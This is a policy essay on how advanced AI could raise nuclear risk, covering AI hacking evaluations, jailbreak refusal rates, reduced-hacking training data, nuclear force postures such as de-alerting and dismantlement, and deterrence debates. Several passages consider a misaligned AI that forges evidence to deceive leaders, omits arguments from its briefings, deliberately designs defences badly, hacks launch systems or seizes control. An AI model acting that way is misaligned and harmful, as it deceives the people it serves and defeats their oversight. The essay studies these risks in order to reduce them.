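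AISI described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Better tools, larger budgets or a human partner could improve the models' results. But real organisations might notice an attack, so 100% is not a minimum success rate against them. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the test did not show that AI could reliably breach any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. However, he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided.

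### Why isolated military networks are different

The Astra models could send messages to their target from the start, but an AI outside an isolated military network would first have to persuade someone to carry something in, tamper with equipment before delivery, or find a connection the operators had overlooked.

Isolation also makes it harder to learn by trial and error, as the Astra models did over many hours. An AI that cannot see how the network responds would have to get much of its attack right in advance, probably against specialised equipment it could not practise on. Even full control of a network would not be enough to launch missiles if crews still had to check the order and turn the keys.

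Another test suggests that today's models have limits against the most difficult targets. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that in its tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges but none in the hardest category, "Elite". Limits like this may not last long, given how badly AISI misjudged its own test.

Nuclear networks may still be vulnerable. Even isolated systems need repairs and updates, and the United States is replacing old command equipment with systems that may be more exposed. Governments are unlikely to publish tests of AI against their own nuclear networks, so outsiders can't know how well those networks would withstand an attack. An AI might also choose an easier target, such as the ordinary phones and news sources that leaders use.

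### What can limit hacking?

The NCSC advises organisations to disconnect whatever does not need the internet, fix flaws within hours, watch constantly for intruders and prepare to isolate damaged systems. According to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*, most of the 337 incidents in the NCSC's latest annual review involved familiar weaknesses, and the NCSC saw no new class of attack that AI had made possible. Basic precautions would therefore stop many of today's attackers, but they might not stop the best models, since Zero Energy already had strong security. An obvious next step is to test whether human or AI defenders could detect a model like GPT-6.2 Astra while it is attacking.

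AI developers can also train their models to refuse more requests from hackers. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can keep asking. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one of ten would work about 59% of the time, so OpenAI also monitors accounts and sets stricter limits for risky ones. However, training a model to refuse other people's requests may not stop it from hacking for its own purposes.

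A model that does not know how to hack would be safer in both cases. The Chinese company Moonshot tried to move in this direction with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyberattack material from its training while keeping general coding skills. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions. It was still better at hacking than Moonshot's previous model.

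The small effect is not surprising, because a model that can fix flaws in code can probably learn to exploit them. Moonshot also planned to publish the model's weights, the files that let others run and modify it, so others could train it on the missing material. AISI found a similar problem with open models that design proteins. Removing dangerous training data worked, but further training could sometimes reverse the effect.

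Measures like these mainly delay the threat. Haigh said open models trail the best closed ones in hacking by four to six months, and expected some to match Astra during 2027. A few months can help if organisations use them to fix their systems, but replacing military equipment usually takes much longer.

### Computer security as nuclear risk reduction

Some work to prevent hacking also reduces nuclear risk. Software with fewer flaws, chips that engineers can check for tampering and better ways to spot intruders would make it harder to fake a missile warning or forge a launch order. Nuclear forces also rely on power grids, telephone networks and contractors that civilian security work can protect. FAS's *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops about biology, hacking, nuclear weapons and the military use of AI, argues that AI risk arises from how these areas interact. It recommends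 stronger cyber defence, as well as independent reviews and human control of AI in systems close to nuclear weapons.

Work to prevent hacking only partly overlaps with work to protect nuclear forces. Helping a hospital fix its computers faster does not protect a missile base, and better civilian methods help the armed forces only if the forces adopt them. Some of the work could even be harmful, because an AI that finds flaws so that people can fix them could also find flaws in a rival's command network. A state that feared this might become more willing to launch first.

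The overlap can still make cyber defence a better investment than work on nuclear systems alone. In the earlier invented example, a misaligned AI had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, including a 1% chance of causing one with nuclear weapons. Suppose also that 40% of the risk from each tool depends on hacking. If defenders halved the success of hacking, the total risk would fall from 10% to 8%, while perfect nuclear safeguards would lower it only to 9%. But better cyber defence would cut the nuclear risk by just 0.2 percentage points, while the nuclear safeguards would remove the full point. The example leaves out the possibility that the AI switches tools, but it shows why the ranking can depend on which catastrophe someone most wants to prevent.

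### Would a more capable AI find another way?

Buterin's estimates about disease were part of a reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In its bad ending, a misaligned AI infects nearly everyone with a dozen engineered diseases, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones to kill the survivors. Buterin objected that the scenario gives the AI extraordinary technology while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argued that if AI can cover the land with factories by 2030, a slightly weaker AI should be able to fit buildings with air filters and sensors.

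Buterin similarly argued that an AI better than everyone else at finding software flaws has an advantage at first, but once developers have such tools too, they can find the flaws before releasing the software. People could also have their own AI systems to warn them of manipulation. Buterin thought it would be enough at first to give these systems to the politicians, officials and programmers who make the most important decisions. This could also help protect a president from being fooled by a faked attack.

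Buterin argued that the defences would not have to be perfect, because a high chance that an attack would even partly fail could deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose. But this argument holds only if the dominant AI does not control the people or machines that provide physical security around the world, cannot disable everyone's defences at once by hacking, and does not control information so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves.

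Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, doubted that the world would meet such conditions. The leading AI might already have the trust of its company and the government, and could use its position to weaken rivals and sabotage defences. Kokotajlo feared that an aligned AI six months behind would lose. In the same discussion, Abram Demski wrote that a superintelligent AI's method would probably be "better than any specific plan we can come up with". Demski added that the best AI systems would also be designing the defences, and could deliberately design them badly.

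Tom Davidson replied that a six-month lead might not matter much, because building factories and other physical infrastructure takes years. People could also ask human experts for a list of the best defences and become suspicious if the AI had left out a good one. Kokotajlo thought the omission would be too easy to explain away, because a company can neglect good ideas for limiting its own power without convincing everyone that it has bad intentions.

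The hacking results give some support to Kokotajlo's view that a lead is important. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on Zero Energy, while its successor succeeded in every run it completed. Davidson's point about factories does not apply to an AI that attacks through computers. It is more persuasive for biology, where an attacker needs equipment and defenders can prepare before a dangerous AI exists.

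Demski is probably right about an AI that is far more capable than people and already runs many of their defences. But such an AI could also find a way around nuclear safeguards, so Demski's argument supports putting AI safety first, not choosing nuclear work over other defences. A less capable AI might have to use methods that people can foresee and block. For example, Mythos 5's attack on a software project failed because one programmer rejected its code. Masks and air filters put in place now would still work if a later AI turned out to be untrustworthy.

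## What would make it harder to detonate many warheads against cities?

Like masks and air filters, some changes to nuclear forces keep working even if a later AI turns out to be untrustworthy. For example, an AI cannot launch a warhead that a state has taken apart. But the changes block different routes to detonation, and a government could reverse some in hours and others only over years.

### Smaller stockpiles

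Once a warhead is dismantled, neither an AI nor a misled president can use it. The world had about 70,300 warheads at the peak in 1986, nearly six times as many as now, and Kristensen and colleagues point out that most of the reduction happened in the 1990s. According to *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), the United States dismantled more than 1,000 warheads a year in that decade but only 69 in 2023. At the 2023 rate, it would need about 19 years to dismantle the roughly 1,342 warheads it has already retired.

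Reversing these cuts would also be slow. The United States still has about 20,000 plutonium cores from old warheads, but it has struggled to restart production of new ones. In 2021, the responsible agency told Congress that it would miss a target of making 80 a year by 2030. Russia might rebuild faster. *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits?* (Knox, 2026), an analysis for the non-profit Union of Concerned Scientists, cites an estimate that Russia can process thousands of warheads a year, though the war in Ukraine may have reduced that capacity.

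The main drawback of giving up stored warheads is that a government loses its reserve. The United States stores about 1,930 warheads in case one of its weapon types develops a fault or its relations with other nuclear states get much worse. Stored warheads are the easiest to give up, but they would also be the hardest for an AI to use. To limit a sudden launch, a state would have to cut the warheads already on missiles.

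### Fewer warheads on each missile

Many missiles can carry several warheads that separate in flight and hit different targets. Removing some warheads limits the harm from any single wrongful launch, whether an AI caused it by breaking in or by deceiving someone. For example, an American missile submarine carries about 90 warheads on its 20 missiles but has room for 160.

All 400 American silo missiles now carry one warhead each, although about half could carry three. Knox explains that the United States removed the extra warheads because a silo holding several is a tempting target. An enemy could destroy them all with fewer warheads, which would give it a reason to strike first and give the president a reason to launch before the attack arrived. Single warheads therefore help both when AI upsets the balance between states and when a president sees a false warning. The START II treaty, which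 Russia and the United States signed in 1993, would have banned multiple warheads on land-based intercontinental missiles but never took effect, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026).

Either country could put the warheads back. Knox estimates that the United States could add about 950 to its submarines in six months and 400 to its silo missiles over several years, and that Russia could add roughly 350 to each kind of missile on a similar schedule. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* puts a more realistic figure for the American submarines at 400 to 500, because a crew with fully loaded missiles could not fire just a few warheads. Light loads therefore have some military advantages, and their main drawback is that the same missiles can hit fewer targets.

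In March 2026, a month after New START expired, the US Air Force tested a silo missile with more than one unarmed warhead, according to Defense Daily's *Two Re-Entry Vehicles Featured In Latest Minuteman III Test, AFGSC Says*. The test may not signal a change of policy, since Kristensen and colleagues report that the Air Force has occasionally run such tests before, and the Air Force says it plans its missile tests long in advance.

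### Retiring silo missiles

Eliminating silo missiles would give a state much less reason to launch on warning, which would help most against a faked attack or a faulty warning system. It would also remove hundreds of the warheads that an AI with unauthorised control could launch within minutes.

Global Zero, a group that campaigns for nuclear disarmament, proposed a plan in 2012 that would have left the United States with 900 strategic warheads and no land-based intercontinental missiles, according to Physics Today's *Overhaul US and Russian nuclear forces, says report* (2012). In 2018 the group suggested phasing out those missiles over ten years.

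Governments are doing the opposite. The United States is replacing its Minuteman III missiles with the new Sentinel, at an estimated cost of $141 billion, not including the new warheads. The Air Force may buy land to build 120 new silos for Sentinel (Hadley, 2026, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*). China has built three silo fields with room for up to 320 missiles and is more than doubling the number of silos for an older type of missile.

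Retiring missiles would be slow to reverse if a state also destroyed the silos. When the Air Force planned to upgrade its existing silos, it expected even that work to take at least ten months per silo. The main drawback is military, because an enemy would have far fewer targets to destroy in a first strike. A state could also delay new missiles. Air Force officials used to say that nobody could extend the life of the Minuteman III, but the office that manages the missile has since concluded that it could serve until 2050.

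### Taking missiles off high alert

A missile on high alert can launch within minutes of an order. Taking it off alert means adding a step that takes hours or days to undo. In *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997), a former missile launch officer and two physicists made the best-known case for doing this. They started from an incident in January 1995, when a Russian early-warning radar detected a scientific rocket rising from near the coast of Norway and officials had minutes to judge whether it was an attack.

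The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Method for Taking Nuclear Missiles Off Hair-Trigger Alert* describes a simple way to prevent a quick launch. Each American silo has a safety switch that stops launch commands from reaching the missile, which maintenance crews already use to protect themselves while they work. If crews turned all the switches and left, someone would have to travel to every silo before the missiles could be launched. A hacker who controlled the entire command network couldn't launch any of them, and a president who believed a false warning would have to wait.

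In 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered 450 Minuteman II missiles off alert, and crews finished the job within two days, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2015). Putting missiles back on alert would take between half a day and several days.

Nobody can visit a submarine on patrol to turn a switch, so submarines need a different method. In 2018, Global Zero proposed that American submarines should need 24 to 72 hours to prepare for a launch instead of minutes. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether a submarine was following such a rule.

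Critics of taking missiles off alert worry that rivals would race to put them back on alert in a crisis. The Hoover Press chapter *De-alerting Strategic Forces* argues that today's forces are already prone to such a race, and that states can avoid it by designing forces that are slower to launch.

### Keeping warheads apart from missiles

Storing warheads separately from their delivery systems is the strongest protection against an AI that seizes control of computers, because people have to fetch the warheads and fit them. It also makes it harder to cause a large launch by deceiving someone, because officers would probably ask questions long before the work was finished.

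Much of the world's arsenal is normally stored apart from the missiles and aircraft that would carry it. Pakistan probably keeps all its warheads in storage, and India stores nearly all of its own, though a few may be on a submarine. Russia says that all its short-range nuclear weapons, about 1,794 by Kristensen and colleagues' count, are in central storage. The United States has kept its bomber weapons off the aircraft since 1992.

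How quickly a state could reload stored warheads depends on the weapon. American crews could load bombers within days or weeks, but reloading the whole submarine fleet would take months and reloading the silos could take years. Stored warheads also need protection from theft and attack, and keeping them at a few sites would leave an enemy fewer places to hit. The drawback would be severe for a country that relies on submarines, because a submarine cannot retaliate while its warheads are on shore. Storage is therefore easier to recommend for bombers and short-range weapons than for submarines.

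### Codes and steps that need people

The codes that unlock weapons can block an unauthorised launch, such as one by a crew that an AI has deceived. They can't stop a launch ordered by a deceived president, because a valid order removes the protection within minutes.

How well a lock works also depends on how people use it. Blair claims that before 1977 the launch centres for American silo missiles used an unlocking code that every crew knew. The Air Force told Congress that this was false. If Blair is right, the military made its own lock almost useless, presumably because it worried more about a valid order failing than about an unauthorised one succeeding. The main drawback of a strict lock is still that the code might not get through after an attack has killed leaders or cut communications.

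Steps that people have to perform on site protect better against hacking because no message can replace them. Two launch crews can fire a squadron of 50 missiles, but if maintenance teams had set the safety switches at every silo to block a launch, people would also have to visit all 50 sites to switch them back. An AI could still trick or bribe some of these people, but it would have to fool more people for longer. These steps take staff time and slow down a launch that a government actually wants. They would protect less if armed forces gave the work to robots.

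### Stopping a missile after launch

Test rockets often carry a small explosive charge so that a safety officer can destroy one that goes off course. A similar device on nuclear missiles could destroy them in flight if someone discovered that the launch was accidental or unauthorised, or if a president learned after ordering it that the warning of an attack was false.

The danger is that an enemy might obtain the signal and use it to destroy a country's retaliatory missiles. A state that feared this would be less confident that it could retaliate. An AI that was good at hacking would make that fear more reasonable, and might also block a genuine signal. Fitting the devices to existing missiles would probably take years. Commanders can already call back bombers, which is a safer way to cancel an attack.

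Missile defences could in principle shoot down a few missiles that an AI had launched. But a shield large enough to stop hundreds might make a rival fear that it could no longer retaliate. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the United States might give up the more ambitious parts of its planned Golden Dome shield in exchange for limits on China's side.

### How many warheads could fly in an hour, a day or a month?

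The American arsenal shows how much these measures differ. Just over half of its 3,700 usable warheads are in storage. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that four or five submarines, each with about 90 warheads, are ready to fire at any time, and that another four or five could be ready in hours or days. The first group and the 400 silo missiles together carry about 800 warheads that could be launched within an hour.

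The next table compares today's forces with four possible changes. It assumes the second group of submarines would be ready within a day and bombers would need longer. Within a month, crews could load the 300 bomber weapons already at air bases and another 480 from central storage. The figures exclude the roughly 100 American bombs in Europe and, except in the last row, any warheads the Navy might add to its submarines during the month.

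| Forces | Within an hour | Within a day | Within a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| All reserve warheads dismantled | 800 | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| Silo missiles retired | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
| All missiles off high alert | 0 | 150–400 | 2,000 |
| All missile warheads in storage | 0 | 0 | 950 |

Dismantling the entire reserve would cut the usable arsenal by more than half without changing the number of warheads that could launch in the first day. Taking missiles off alert would prevent any launch in the first hour, but the United States would have just as many weapons after a month. The range for the first day comes from two estimates of how fast crews could work. In 1994 US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, said that changing the status of 580 silo missiles would take about four days, or roughly 150 missiles a day. The Union of Concerned Scientists'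 fastest estimate is that all 400 missiles could be ready in half a day.

The last row assumes that the Navy could load about 160 warheads a month onto submarines, the rate Knox gives, and that crews could refit only a few silo missiles. This scenario is roughly equivalent to the United States adopting China's traditional practice. Most of the 950 warheads would be on bombers.

If an AI broke into a launch system, the first hour would matter most, because people would start disconnecting equipment once they noticed. Retiring the silo missiles would halve the number of warheads at risk to 400, but those could still cause a famine that killed billions of people if the high estimates of soot are right. Taking only the silo missiles off alert would have the same effect in the first hour and be much cheaper. Neither change would do much against a government that spent a month preparing for war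 because AI had convinced it that an attack was coming. Limiting that danger means reducing the numbers in the last column.

### Do leaders' choices matter?

Aird suggested that changes to forces could help against a misaligned AI, but that making leaders less willing to attack cities would be roughly useless. This is mostly right if the AI fires the weapons itself, because a president's promise never to use nuclear weapons first can't block a false order sent by a computer, while a switch at the silo can.

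If an AI launched a few missiles, the attacked country's leaders would still decide whether to retaliate, so a hotline and a cautious doctrine could keep the launch from becoming a much larger catastrophe. These measures would help less if the AI had launched hundreds of missiles.

Aird's claim fails when the AI works by deceiving leaders. The chance that a faked attack causes a launch is then:

P(launch) = P(leader believes it) × P(leader orders a launch, having believed it)

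Better evidence makes a leader less likely to believe a fake, and a greater reluctance to use nuclear weapons makes a leader who believes it less likely to launch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fake has a 20% chance of surviving a check and that a leader who believed it would order a launch half the time. The chance of a launch is then 10% with one check and 2% with a second, independent check. A doctrine that also halves the leader's willingness to launch reduces it to 1%. But the second check adds nothing if both checks rely on a network that the AI controls.

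More time allows more checks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Disarmament United States* imagines hackers putting a message like Hawaii's false missile alert into national warning systems, and recommends taking missiles off prompt launch so that leaders have longer to assess it. A fairly short delay would be enough in this case, because a president who waited half an hour would learn from the absence of explosions that the warning was false. Additional days would add little.

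A longer delay would help with deceptions that would not come to light on their own. An AI might forge intelligence that a rival was planning to attack next week, or work as an adviser and leave the best arguments for restraint out of its briefings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that a panellist at a meeting of experts in February 2026 said slow human communication between rivals can itself calm a crisis. Participants thought using AI to support nuclear decisions could carry extreme risks. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, fears in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that AI will leave less time for decisions by speeding up war and giving commanders ready-made lists of options. Kimball wants nuclear states to stop planning for prompt retaliation.

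Extra time also gives an AI longer to forge more evidence for its story. The time helps only if leaders use it to consult sources the AI does not control, such as an ambassador they can meet in person or a radar on a separate network.

Aird was therefore right to favour changes to forces but too quick to dismiss changes to leaders' choices. Taking missiles off alert is especially useful because it temporarily blocks an AI from controlling them directly and also gives a deceived leader time to discover the truth. A pledge or a new doctrine helps only when the AI needs a person to decide to launch.

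### What followed the end of New START

It is unclear whether governments would adopt any of these measures. New START limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. It expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the two countries without a binding limit for the first time in more than half a century. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that inspections had already stopped in 2020 during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and that Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

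President Putin had offered to respect the limits for another year without inspections. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but did not accept it. Hours after the treaty expired, he called it "badly negotiated" and asked for a new one (Tandon, 2026, *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*). His administration insists that a new agreement include China.

China has refused to join Russia and the United States in limiting nuclear arsenals, saying its forces are on a completely different scale. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, still thousands fewer than Russia or the United States has. Freezing all three arsenals would preserve that gap, while equal limits would require the other two countries to make enormous cuts.

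Trump, Putin and Xi discussed nuclear weapons as a group for the first time in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. At the 80-minute meeting, they declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls this "useful but woefully insufficient". The three countries made a similar declaration in 2022, and they have discussed nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010 without agreeing on any cuts. No formal negotiations on limits are under way. The association proposes that all five countries freeze the size of their forces while Russia and the United States negotiate a replacement for New START.

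These measures would be hard to verify while the countries distrust each other too much to allow inspectors. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that they could use satellites to count each other's silos, mobile launchers, submarine missile tubes and bombers. Satellite images can show that a silo has been demolished, but not how many warheads are inside a missile or whether a submarine crew needs three days to prepare a launch.

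Neither Russia nor the United States appears to have begun a large build-up since February. But that month the US Air Force said it was ready, if ordered, to put more warheads on its silo missiles and return 30 B-52 bombers to nuclear duty, according to Il Giornale's *Gli Usa rialzano lo scudo atomico*. A freeze would be easier to agree on now than after either side had started a build-up.

### The near-trillion-dollar programme

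The United States plans to spend $946 billion on nuclear forces from 2025 to 2034, or about $95 billion a year, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025).

| Purpose | Cost, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Operating and supporting nuclear forces | 357 |
| New missiles, submarines, bombers and their weapons | 309 |
| Command, control, communications and early warning | 79 |
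| Weapons laboratories and factories | 72 |
| Likely cost overruns | 129 |

The total is 25% higher than the office's estimate from two years earlier, partly because it covers a later decade. The new total could be too low because it leaves out an 81% cost overrun on Sentinel, as Reuters reporter Landay points out.

This spending makes some measures harder to adopt, because new missiles and silos can last for decades and companies, military bases and nearby towns come to depend on the work. But the programme could also pay for some protections at little extra cost. Engineers already replacing launch equipment could add steps that people must perform on site, and the $79 billion for command and warning systems could buy better independent checks.

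The president could order many of the quickest changes without Congress or another country. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that turning the safety switches would take only a presidential order. The president could also order the military to put fewer warheads on submarines or store more bomber weapons away from air bases. But the next president could cancel those orders just as easily.

Congress would have to agree to retire the silo missiles, because it requires the Air Force to deploy 400 of them. It also controls the money for Sentinel, and its 2026 defence bill authorised $3.8 billion for the missile, $1.2 billion more than the Pentagon had requested, despite delays and rising costs. A treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

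In Russia and China, the people to persuade are even fewer and harder for outsiders to reach. According to *Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), Russia has nearly finished modernising its forces, so it has fewer large purchases left to cancel. China is still choosing how many of its new silos to fill and how many warheads to keep on missiles. In the United States, the Air Force aims to get new approval for Sentinel, its new silo missile, by the end of 2026 and to have the first missiles in service in the early 2030s (U.S. Air Force, *Delivering deterrence*, 2026). American opponents of silo missiles therefore have a better chance of stopping new ones in the next few years than after the Air Force has built them.

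## Could changes to nuclear forces backfire?

Anything that makes nuclear weapons harder for an AI to use is likely to make them harder for their owners to use too, and nuclear states rely on the threat of using them. Critics of cuts therefore worry that a small or slow force might be easier for an enemy to destroy. They also worry that a country with advanced AI might more easily dominate rivals that had fewer nuclear weapons, and that leaders might take more risks if they expected a nuclear war to do less damage.

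### Could an enemy destroy a smaller force?

A state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, its second-strike capability, depends on how many of its weapons would survive, not on how many it has. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed how AI might affect this ability. They said an attacker could remove it by destroying all the weapons at once, cutting the communications that carry the order to retaliate, or shooting down the missiles that survived.

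AI might help an attacker find hidden weapons. Submarines are hard to find because radar barely penetrates seawater and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide without detecting each other. But AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that radar satellites could spot the wakes of moving submarines, that laser satellites could detect submarines as deep as 200 metres in clear weather, and that underwater drones could then follow them. Russia and China also carry some missiles on trucks. AI could search satellite images for these trucks much faster than human analysts, leaving the attacker a smaller area to bomb.

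The defending state can respond cheaply by hanging netting over roads, building dummy trucks or playing recorded submarine noise underwater. AI could also help. Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, recommends that the US military look for ways to use AI for deception. Winter-Levy cited a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least another 20 years.

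Pimpale thinks a disarming strike has always been possible but too expensive, and that AI could lower the price. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can always afford to overwhelm the defence. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the attacker has no such AI, the advantage shifts to the defender. Pimpale expects that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s.

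Pimpale's own figures make a tenfold cost reduction look optimistic. Research, development and administration account for roughly half to 70% of spending at two rocket companies. Even if AI did all that work for free, costs would fall by no more than about 70%, so reaching a tenfold reduction would also require much cheaper parts and manufacturing. Pimpale does expect parts to get cheaper, because much of their price covers engineering and testing.

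An attacker also couldn't test the plan. A navy can practise following one submarine, but it can't rehearse destroying every submarine, truck and silo within minutes. Hackers can't test their software on a rival's real command network, because the rival might take the intrusion for the start of an attack. They would have to use a model of the network, which would be only as accurate as their knowledge of the rival's secrets. Lalwani doubted that a president would stake everything on an AI system having located all of China's nuclear weapons.

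Whether a nuclear force survives an attack depends more on how many separate targets the attacker has to find than on how many warheads the force has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each submarine at sea, independently of the others. The attacker would have a 43% chance of destroying all the submarines in a group of eight, and a 66% chance in a group of four. Removing half the warheads from each submarine would change neither figure. Both figures understate the attacker's chances, because one breakthrough in sensors could expose every submarine at once. That risk is a good reason to keep more than one kind of weapon.

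Badly chosen cuts could also increase the risk of an AI-driven nuclear catastrophe by making a state fear being disarmed. Guest warned that this fear is dangerous even if it is mistaken. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states are less likely to use AI in risky ways in their nuclear systems when they are confident they could retaliate. A state that fears losing this ability may prepare to launch on warning or let junior commanders decide. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, add that more states might build systems that retaliate automatically. Winter-Levy gave more mundane examples, such as driving missile trucks faster and communicating with them less, which would make accidents more likely.

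### Would cuts remove a check on a state with better AI?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that nuclear deterrence is one of the main limits on what a technologically superior country can do to its rivals. Disputes between nuclear states, they say, depend less on wealth or weapons than on which side cares more and is willing to take more risk. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States still can't force Russia to give way on the issues Russia cares about most. A country with far better AI would face the same limit as long as its rivals could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

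Fearon makes a similar argument in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He writes that it is dangerous to invade a country that can destroy some of the invader's cities, however good the invader's drones are. Stopping the defender's missiles might not be enough, because the defender could smuggle nuclear weapons into those cities.

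This protection covers only what a country would plausibly fight a nuclear war over. Goldstein and Salib note that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, and they expect a country with a large lead in AI to win many proxy wars. The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes how the leading country could also get around deterrence by making a series of demands, each too small to justify a nuclear war.

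Nuclear retaliation also deters governments more than it would deter a misaligned AI. A commenter on the same essay noted that an AI could restore itself from backups after a war and might accept losing 99% of its own side. Nuclear weapons would therefore be a poor defence against the most capable systems, although this reasoning would not apply to an AI that still depended on today's power stations and chip factories.

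North Korea, which has only about 60 warheads, offers some evidence of how much of the check on governments would survive deep cuts. According to Winter-Levy, the United States and South Korea have a combined economic advantage over it of about 1,000 to one, yet they have had little success in forcing it to do anything it strongly opposes. Its warheads are not the only reason, because it also has artillery within range of Seoul and support from China.

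AI could make a small nuclear force a weaker deterrent. The next table shows how many of a rival's warheads would still get through if an attacker could destroy 95% of them and shoot down half the rest, which is far better than anyone can do now.

| Warheads before the attack | Survive the first strike | Reach their targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 75 | about 38 |
| 400 | 20 | 10 |
| 60 | 3 | 1 or 2 |

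Ten nuclear explosions over cities would probably deter almost any government, but one or two might not, especially if the attacker hoped to stop every warhead. On these numbers, Russia and the United States could make large cuts and still deter a country with much better AI, but could not safely reduce to a few dozen warheads each.

Xia and colleagues estimate that even 100 small warheads used on cities could cause a famine that killed 255 million people. An arsenal large enough to deter a state with very advanced AI could therefore still cause a catastrophe. Cuts can make the catastrophe smaller, but only more radical disarmament could rule it out, and then the state leading in AI would have to be restrained in some other way.

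### Could the threat of sabotage replace nuclear deterrence?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before it produced a system that could dominate that power or escape human control. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from racing ahead. They call the arrangement "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

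The sabotage could escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often. If that did not work, it could launch an open cyberattack on the cooling or power supply of the project's data centres, then bomb them, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree in advance on what these steps mean, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also recommend putting data centres far from cities and allowing inspections to show rivals when a data centre is only running ordinary services.

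The threat may not work. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether hacking could stop a rival's project. They also doubt that a state would risk nuclear war over activity that looks harmless, unless the rival's AI was visibly improving itself very quickly. Pimpale adds that sabotage has to come early, since wrecking a data centre does little good once the rival has trained a powerful AI. A rival could also keep copies elsewhere.

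Sabotage could take over some of the work of nuclear deterrence but probably not all of it. The early steps of sabotage need spies and hackers rather than warheads, so they would remain possible even after complete nuclear disarmament. But a country that bombed a data centre would rely on its own nuclear weapons to deter the victim from responding with a full-scale war. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that MAIM adds to mutual assured destruction and does not replace it.

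Such a bombing could also start the catastrophe that the cuts were supposed to prevent. A state that had given up many of its weapons might be especially quick to see an attack on its power stations as the start of a nuclear strike. Governments that want fewer nuclear weapons would do better to slow an AI race with spying and inspections than with missile strikes.

A dominant state could also be limited without bombs or sabotage. According to *Against racing to AGI*, AI companies can't currently stop a determined government from stealing their models, which makes a long lead hard to keep. A lead may also need to be very large to bring military control. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States focus on being able to withstand rivals' new AI-based weapons, instead of trying to win the race or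 slow it down.

### How rapid AI progress could lead to war

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that very fast AI progress could raise the risk of nuclear war even if nobody lost control of an AI. The argument builds on Fearon's older theory of war, which holds that because war is wasteful, there should usually be a deal that both sides prefer to fighting. A theory of war therefore has to explain why they fail to reach that deal.

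Rival states might fight rather than make a deal, partly because they can't trust each other to keep it. Today a state that breaks its promises can expect others to punish it later. A state about to gain overwhelming power would have less to fear, and it could not easily prove that it would use that power kindly. Its rival might decide to fight while it still had a chance, possibly before the new technology existed.

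Another reason is secrecy, which can lead both sides to expect to win. Secrecy would increase if military technology changed every few months. Cotton-Barratt also worries that leaders might simply make mistakes, because they would be in a situation nobody had experienced before, perhaps with national pride at stake.

AI could raise the expected risk of nuclear conflict even if it is as likely to lower the risk as to raise it. Aird and Aldred roughly estimate a 1% yearly chance of nuclear conflict. If AI is equally likely to divide that chance by ten or multiply it by ten, the average of the two results, 0.1% and 10%, is about 5%, five times the original risk.

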